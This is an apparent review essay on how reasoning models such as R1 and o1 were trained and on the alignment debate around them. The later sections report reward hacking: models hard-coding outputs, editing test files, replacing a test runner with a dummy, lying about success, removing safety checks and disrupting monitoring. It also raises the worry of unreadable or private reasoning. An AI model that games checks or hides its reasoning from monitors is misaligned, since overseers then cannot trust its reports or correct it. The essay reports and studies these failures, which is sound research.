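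A reply to Hoogland's January comment gave an example of the same problem from an older experiment, in which a model learned to write summaries that a reward model would score highly. After moderate training, it wrote a sensible summary of a post by a 28-year-old who wanted to take up gymnastics. After too much training, it wrote a misspelled rant about the same person, the kind of text that the reward model scored highly but human readers did not.

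### Did self-correction emerge?

R1-Zero shows that backtracking and error correction can appear without anyone writing examples of them, and OpenAI's researchers had reported the same of o1. While working on an equation with nested square roots, an intermediate version of R1-Zero broke off and wrote "Wait, wait. Wait. That's an aha moment I can flag here." DeepSeek also counted ten words that suggest reflection, such as "mistake", "verify" and "wait", and found that they became five to seven times as common during training. "Wait" was nearly absent at first and spiked after step 8,000.

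At step 8,200, DeepSeek doubled the maximum length of an attempt from 32,768 to 65,536 tokens, and both accuracy and length jumped. The surge in "wait" came at about the same point, so some of it may just reflect longer attempts, which contain more words of every kind.

A bigger question is how much of the behaviour was already in the base model. *DeepSeek-R1* acknowledges that the pretraining data included a lot of mathematics and code, and many web pages containing answers from OpenAI's models. DeepSeek gives the base model's knowledge cutoff as July 2024, two months before o1 came out, so those answers presumably came from ordinary chat models. As a further check, DeepSeek applied reinforcement learning to Qwen2-Math-7B, a small mathematics model released in August 2024. The resulting model scored 22.3% on the 2024 AIME, compared with 7.9% for the standard chat version of Qwen2-Math-7B.

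This makes it unlikely that the models were simply copying o1. But people also correct themselves in ordinary writing, and the Qwen2 figures measure accuracy rather than backtracking. In the Countdown experiments by Gandhi and colleagues, the model that improved most already backtracked sometimes before reinforcement learning. DeepSeek similarly suggests that pretraining lets the model produce plausible attempts, and reinforcement learning picks out and strengthens the good ones. On this account, the habit of backtracking comes from pretraining, and reinforcement learning makes it frequent and useful.

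The released R1 is much weaker evidence of emergence than R1-Zero. Its training began with readable chains of thought from R1-Zero that human annotators and another model had rewritten in a conversational first-person style, with a preference for examples that included reflection and checking. DeepSeek says that R1's lively reasoning patterns "primarily reflect DeepSeek-engineered heuristics".

A model can also learn this kind of reasoning without reinforcement learning, if it has a good model to copy. In *s1*, Muennighoff, Yang and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model on just 1,000 questions with chains of thought from one of Google's Gemini reasoning models. Training took 26 minutes on 16 GPUs. Accuracy on the 2024 AIME rose from 26.7% to 50%, higher than o1-preview's 44.6%.

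They then made the model reason for longer. Whenever it was about to stop, they prevented it from stopping and added the word "Wait". In one example, the model had counted two r's in "raspberry", and after the added "Wait" it reread the question and found three. The method raised the AIME score from 50% to 57%, which is only two more correct answers on a 30-problem test. The gains levelled off after about six interventions, and too many could send the model into loops.

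The choice of examples mattered a lot. When Muennighoff and colleagues picked 1,000 questions at random, or picked the ones with the longest reasoning, AIME accuracy fell by around 30% on average. Training on all 59,000 questions in their pool was not much better than training on their chosen 1,000.

The most useful result in *s1* for the essay's question is that accuracy rose with test-time compute in a model that had no reinforcement learning of its own on these problems. OpenAI's plot of the same trend is therefore weak evidence about which training method produced o1. *s1* doesn't show that anyone could have built the first reasoning model this way, though, because its 1,000 examples came from a model that could already reason at length.

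### What OpenAI has said about o1

OpenAI's statements fit the idea that o1 runs no separate search when it answers. Soon after the release, an OpenAI researcher said on Twitter that o1 was a single model rather than a system. In December 2024 OpenAI announced o3, o1's successor. The Decoder's *OpenAI's o3 model shows major gains through reinforcement learning scaling* reports that OpenAI researcher Nat McAleese described the whole series as "just" language models with reinforcement learning on top. The article likens the training to AlphaGo's because the model works towards a clearly defined goal, such as correctly solving a mathematics problem.

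OpenAI attributed o3 to "further scaling up RL beyond o1", as quoted in the LessWrong post *o3*. The size of the increase is uncertain because OpenAI hasn't disclosed how much compute o1's reasoning training took. Epoch AI's *How far can reasoning models scale* infers from one of OpenAI's graphs that o3's reasoning training took ten times as much.

The most detailed account is OpenAI's *Competitive Programming with Large Reasoning Models* (February 2025). It compares o1 and o3 with o1-ioi, the version of o1 specially trained for the olympiad. The ratings below come from simulated contests on Codeforces, a competitive programming site.

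| System | Hand-built selection among attempts | Codeforces rating |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | No | 808 |
| o1-preview | No | 1258 |
| o1 | No | 1673 |
| o1-ioi | No | 1807 |
| o1-ioi | Discards programs that fail the public tests | 2092 |
| o1-ioi | Full strategy | 2214 |
| o3 (early version) | No | 2724 |

In its full strategy for the olympiad, OpenAI split each problem into its scored parts and sampled 10,000 programs for each part. It grouped the programs that gave identical outputs on test inputs the model had written. It then ranked the groups, partly with a learned scoring function, and submitted up to 50 programs per problem, starting with the hardest parts.

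This kind of search clearly helped, but o3 did better without it. Extra training took o1 from 1673 to 1807, and selection raised that to 2214. o3 reached 2724. The olympiad results were similar. With 50 submissions per problem, o1-ioi scored 213 and o3 scored 396. o1-ioi needed 10,000 submissions per problem to reach 362, just above the gold medal threshold.

*Competitive Programming with Large Reasoning Models* presents this as a win for reinforcement learning over hand-built strategies, and it mostly is. But o3 had far more training compute than o1, so the comparison doesn't rule out that selection would improve o3's results. OpenAI also used some selection in o3's olympiad run, sampling 1,024 programs per problem and submitting the 50 on which the model had spent the most test-time compute.

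The paper reports that OpenAI trained o1 to write and run code while it reasons, which Hoogland's account doesn't mention. o1 can check whether a program compiles and passes the supplied tests, and then revise it. This still happens within a single attempt, so it is compatible with implicit search. But in programming, at least, o1 can find mistakes by running its code, without having to notice them by rereading its own text. o3 went further and learned to write a slow but reliable program to check the answers of its fast one. OpenAI reports that such strategies emerged from training.

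This evidence makes plain outcome-based reinforcement learning the best guess for how o1 was trained, too. R1 reached o1's level through training without tree search or process rewards, an approach Lambert had proposed in Interconnects. OpenAI cites R1 and Kimi k1.5, another Chinese reasoning model, as independent evidence that learning to reason in a chain of thought improves performance in mathematics and programming.

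But the argument from R1 to o1 is by analogy. DeepSeek found one way to reach o1's scores, and OpenAI may have used another several months earlier. The main text of OpenAI's paper doesn't name the algorithm or the reward. The learned scoring function in the olympiad system shows that OpenAI had a useful learned verifier. The company could have used something similar in training to score o1's attempts, or even the individual steps.

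## What does this kind of training imply for self-improvement and alignment?

Hoogland's essay ends with forecasts, starting with how far test-time compute could grow. He borrows Noam Brown's argument that a typical query cost about a cent, but people would pay millions of dollars to solve some problems. Going from one cent to a million dollars is an increase of eight orders of magnitude.

Spending soon moved up that range. *Implications of the inference scaling paradigm for AI safety* reports that o3, at its most expensive setting, cost about $3,000 per task on ARC-AGI, a visual reasoning test. In *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (July 2026), Anthropic reported that its Claude Mythos Preview model, working with one researcher, found an attack that effectively halved the key strength of HAWK, a candidate US standard for digital signatures. The work took 60 hours and about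 $100,000 in usage costs, seven orders of magnitude above a cent. That figure covers a long collaboration rather than a single query, so it is only loosely comparable with Brown's range.

Brown's argument addresses how much people would pay but not what they would get for it. Gwern, commenting on the inference scaling essay in January 2025, compared test-time search to a stimulant that raises scores at once but soon stops helping, after which only a smarter model can do better. Gwern therefore thought that much of the point of o1 was to produce training data for its successor. When o1 happens to reach a right answer, the developer can remove the dead ends from its reasoning and train the next model on what remains.

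Hoogland had made a similar forecast, citing a press report that o1 was generating data for OpenAI's next large model, Orion. OpenAI released Orion as GPT-4.5 in February 2025 and said the model's training techniques used data derived from smaller models, though it didn't name o1. At the launch of GPT-5 that August, OpenAI researcher Sébastien Bubeck said earlier models had helped generate its training data.

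R1 is a better documented case. DeepSeek trained R1 partly on roughly 800,000 examples, which contain about 4.3 billion tokens, or 0.03% of the number in the base model's pretraining data. DeepSeek also fine-tuned six smaller models on these examples, without any reinforcement learning. The table, from *DeepSeek-R1*, compares two of these smaller models with other models. Scores are the percentage correct on one attempt, and LiveCodeBench is a programming test.

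| Model | AIME 2024 | GPQA Diamond | LiveCodeBench |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 9.3 | 49.9 | 32.9 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 16.0 | 65.0 | 38.9 |
| Qwen 7B, distilled from R1 | 55.5 | 49.1 | 37.6 |
| Qwen 32B, reinforcement learning only | 47.0 | 55.0 | 40.2 |
| Qwen 32B, distilled from R1 | 72.6 | 62.1 | 57.2 |
| R1 | 79.8 | 71.5 | 65.9 |

Distilling R1 into the 32-billion-parameter model worked far better than training that model with over 10,000 steps of reinforcement learning. But the distilled models still scored below R1 on all three tests. Distillation passes on abilities the teacher already has, and to surpass its teacher, a model needs another source of information, such as a verifier that picks out the teacher's rare successes.

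One commenter on the inference scaling essay thought this type of training would hit a ceiling because the questions and answers seemed to come from human annotators. If the Riemann hypothesis lay far beyond anything humans could annotate, the commenter argued, such training would never solve it. An AI-assisted proof of the Riemann hypothesis arrived in November 2026. The proof shows that AI can help solve a problem whose answer no human annotator could have supplied, but it doesn't refute the commenter's claim, because it doesn't show which training methods made it possible.

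Hoogland also wrote that self-improvement had so far looked more like a model generating and curating its own training data than like a model solving engineering problems. This was a fair description in 2024, but AI now does the research and engineering too. In *TasteVal* (October 2026), Jaffe and Sherburn had Claude Opus 5.5 design experiments for eight open-ended AI research tasks while a separate coding agent ran them. Opus 5.5 was 2.3 times as efficient with experimental compute as the best attempt on each task among 24 human experts.

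### Prediction, decision and evaluation

The essay barely argues about alignment. It calls training in the style of AlphaZero "frightening" but doesn't explain why. Hoogland said more in short companion notes on LessWrong, one of which compares o1 with AIXI, a theoretical agent that combines ideal prediction with ideal decision-making. In simplified form, AIXI follows the policy

$$\pi^* = \arg\max_{\pi} \sum_{\nu} 2^{-K(\nu)}\, V_{\nu}^{\pi}$$

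A policy π is a rule for choosing actions. Each ν is a possible world that a computer program could simulate, and K(ν) is the length of the shortest such program, so simpler worlds get more weight. V is the total reward the policy would earn in that world. AIXI uses the weights to predict and the maximisation to choose its actions, but no real computer could run it.

Hoogland says o1 is not AIXI, but he sees the same two components in it. The pretrained language model supplies prediction, and reinforcement learning on chains of thought supplies decision-making. He calls reasoning models the first true AI agents and suggests that perhaps only more compute is missing.

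A commenter objected that he had skipped evaluation. In the formula, AIXI receives its reward from outside and never has to work out what counts as success, but a language model's developers have to supply that judgement. The commenter thought nobody knew how to do this well outside formally checkable fields such as mathematics and code, where o1 had made its big gains. This is also part of the alignment problem, since better prediction and decision-making only make an agent better at pursuing whatever the reward measures.

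In another note, Hoogland warned that safety researchers were neglecting search and reinforcement learning, and that they would regret no longer treating AlphaZero as a guide to future AI. He thought AI systems often begin by imitating people and later do better without it. AlphaGo started from human games, while AlphaZero learned only by playing itself. Language models start from human text, and Hoogland left readers to infer the next step.

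Commenters replied that AlphaZero had a reward it could not cheat and could generate unlimited games, and that few real tasks offer either. R1-Zero only partly fits Hoogland's pattern. DeepSeek skipped human demonstrations of reasoning but still needed human text, because it began with a model trained on 14.8 trillion tokens, mostly from web pages and e-books.

### Small models and large computers

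After R1's release, Hoogland argued that many governance proposals assume only a few organisations will have the compute to build advanced AI. In his view, hardware controls become much less useful against proliferation if developers can fit advanced abilities into models that run on ordinary hardware. He noted that a distilled 7-billion-parameter model beat GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet on hard mathematics tests.

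The small model's mathematics result is real but narrow. In the table, the model did no better than GPT-4o on science questions and slightly worse than Claude 3.5 Sonnet at programming.

The main reply to Hoogland was that compute still matters when everyone has the same model, because those with more hardware can run more copies and let them think longer. The inference scaling essay applies the same reasoning to model theft. Smaller models are easier to steal, but a terrorist group would struggle to pay for much output from a model that needs a lot of test-time compute. This protection weakens as running costs fall. The essay estimates that they fall about tenfold a year, at which rate a $3,000 task would cost $3 after three years.

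### What an outcome reward encourages

In *o1 is a bad idea*, the AI safety researcher Abram Demski argued more directly against this kind of training. Demski thought ordinary language models had turned out better than many people feared. They absorb informal human concepts from text, so when GPT-4 is asked for a plan to eliminate cancer, it doesn't propose killing everyone who could get it. But these concepts are rough copies, and they may fail under heavy optimisation. In Demski's view, o1 relied more on reinforcement learning and so brought back the old danger that developers would cause a catastrophe if they failed to specify exactly what they value.

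Demski also worried that o1's reasoning might become hard to read. When GPT-4 reasons step by step, the text it writes is, in a weak sense, how it reaches the answer. o1's training rewards any pattern of text that leads to better answers, including subtle ways for the model to prompt itself. Demski wrote that o1 could, in principle, learn a new internal language.

One commenter doubted that this training would produce dangerous power-seeking. Systems learn slowly when rewards arrive only after a very long task, so the commenter expected developers to favour systems that get frequent feedback, whose goals would stay close to the training task. The commenter also pointed out that chess programs have been superhuman for years without trying to gain power outside the game. The reply was that chess is a closed world, but language models deal with the real world, where a similar skill at finding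 winning strategies could have effects. How much this matters depends on how long and open-ended the training tasks become.

The inference scaling essay was originally more hopeful. It predicted more reinforcement learning but said that applying it to chains of thought would amount to "process-based supervision", which rewards sound reasoning rather than results. After a comment from the AI forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo, the author withdrew this claim and wrote that more reinforcement learning of this kind would be bad news for safety, but kept the essay's overall verdict of "weakly positive".

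The author was right to withdraw it. Under plain outcome-based training, every token in an attempt gets the same credit, so a lucky guess in a correct solution earns as much as the careful steps around it. Suppose some habit h appears in a share p(h) of attempts, and r is the score. Before any rescaling, the average push towards the habit is

$$p(h)\,\big(\mathbb{E}[r \mid h] - \mathbb{E}[r]\big)$$

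Training strengthens any habit that makes an attempt more likely to pass, whether the habit is checking the arithmetic, guessing from a pattern or tampering with the test. For example, if 25% of all attempts pass but 40% of those with a particular habit do, training strengthens that habit. Sound reasoning gets stronger only to the extent that it raises the score. In the discussion of the essay, one participant reported that o1 had reached the right answer with a wrong proof on nearly every question of the Putnam, a university mathematics competition. A grader that checks only final answers would give those attempts full marks.

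### Reward hacking

In early 2025, Hoogland wrote about reward hacking in Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet. During training, the model sometimes got past tests by writing the expected outputs directly into its code or by changing the test files. Hoogland thought that old failures of reinforcement learning were coming back, and that frontier models were providing evidence against some people's argument that reward models would soon be good enough to understand human values.

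One reply blamed crude tests, arguing that unit tests are not sophisticated reward models and that an earlier Claude model could have checked whether the new one was really doing the work. Another participant described an odd case from Anthropic's tests, in which Claude 3.7 Sonnet made a program seven times faster by honest means, but its further changes made some of the checks fail. It then hard-coded values to pass them and submitted a version slower than the honest one. This looks more like a habit triggered by failure than a calculated attempt to get the highest score.

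*Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues, 2025), a study from OpenAI, gives the reply some support. It compared two copies of a model from the o3-mini family, trained by reinforcement learning on the same kinds of programming task. One had a weak grader that didn't detect changes to the unit tests, and by the end of training it cheated about 80% of the time. The other had a stricter grader and attempted to cheat close to 0% of the time.

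The researchers then looked for wider effects. Both copies scored 0% on the main misalignment test, which uses 44 prompts to check for malicious intent or encouragement of illegal or unethical acts. But the cheating copy was more likely to give confident answers to questions that required tools it didn't have, and to remove safety checks that got in the way of its objective. It was no more likely to invent facts about events after its training data ended. When the researchers instead rewarded o3-mini for bad advice or insecure code, it became significantly and broadly misaligned in many cases.

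Yudelson and Ivanov found even less spillover in *Reward Hacking Without Egregious Misalignment in an RL-Only Setting* (2026). They trained two open models, Kimi K2.5 and GPT-OSS 120b, on varied programming tasks that could be cheated. GPT-OSS often wrote "let's cheat" in its reasoning and learned to replace the program that ran the tests with a dummy that always reported success. Both models also cheated more on some unfamiliar tasks, but they stayed close to zero on tests for sabotage and other serious misbehaviour. (Kimi sometimes disrupted monitoring, but it had done that before the training too.) Telling the models during training that cheating was evil didn't make them broadly misaligned either.

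Nearly all the tasks in this experiment involved programming, and Yudelson and Ivanov acknowledge that their training may have been too weak. Still, neither study found that reward hacking alone makes a reasoning model generally malicious. The evidence for narrower harms, such as deception about tools, is mixed.

Cheating is common. Rogero (2026) collected recent figures in *The State of Reward Hacking in AI* for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an AI safety organisation. The evaluator METR found that Claude Opus 4.6 tried to reward hack in about 80% of its attempts at tasks in an early version of one programming test. The software company Cursor had an auditing model review 731 runs by Claude Opus 4.8 Max on another programming test. In 63% of the successful runs, the auditor judged that Claude had retrieved a known solution instead of working one out.

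These rates come from demanding tests and don't describe everyday use. The research group Transluce classed nearly 2% of real coding sessions as containing severe cheating, which included lying about success and weakening oversight. It is also unclear whether stronger models cheat more. Rogero reports that cheating increases with capability on some benchmarks and decreases on one.

Better graders help, but they have to improve as the models do. In a 2025 METR test, adding "Please do not reward hack" to the prompt lowered the rate of reward hacking only from 80% to 70%. When developers block one way of cheating, agents often look for another. In a 2026 assessment of incidents involving cybersecurity tests, Anthropic acknowledged that its pre-release audits had not warned it of misalignment as severe as it later found, and that reducing reward hacking was getting harder. Crude tests therefore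 explain where much of the cheating starts, but fixing it has been harder than that explanation suggests.

### Readability and reward

R1-Zero's training didn't reward readable reasoning, and its chains of thought sometimes switched between English and Chinese. Gwern compared this to the way game-playing agents often jitter while waiting for something to happen. The extra movements don't affect the score, so training never removes them, and penalising them too early can stop the agent from exploring. A reasoning model likewise has to try many things before it finds a right answer, and training doesn't remove odd detours that do no harm.

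For R1, DeepSeek added a language reward equal to the share of words in the intended language:

$$R_{\text{language}} = \frac{\text{words in the target language}}{\text{all words}}$$

A chain of thought with 900 English words and 100 Chinese words scores 0.9 on an English question. A correct answer is worth 1, so using that much Chinese would increase a model's expected reward only if it raised the chance of a correct answer by more than about ten percentage points.

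DeepSeek measured the effect on a distilled 7-billion-parameter model. Without the language reward, language mixing got steadily worse during reinforcement learning. With it, the language stayed consistent, mathematics scores were about the same and programming scores fell slightly, but the experiment covered only one small model. The reward counts words without checking their meaning, so it would not prevent the private language Demski feared if that language used English words. Reasoning text can help people oversee a model, but it may not be a complete or accurate account of how the model reached its answer.

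Gwern suggested first letting a model solve problems any way it can, then demanding tidier solutions. DeepSeek did something similar when it started R1's training on rewritten versions of R1-Zero's reasoning. AIME accuracy dropped at first, which DeepSeek attributes to the small number of rewritten examples, but later training more than made up for the drop.
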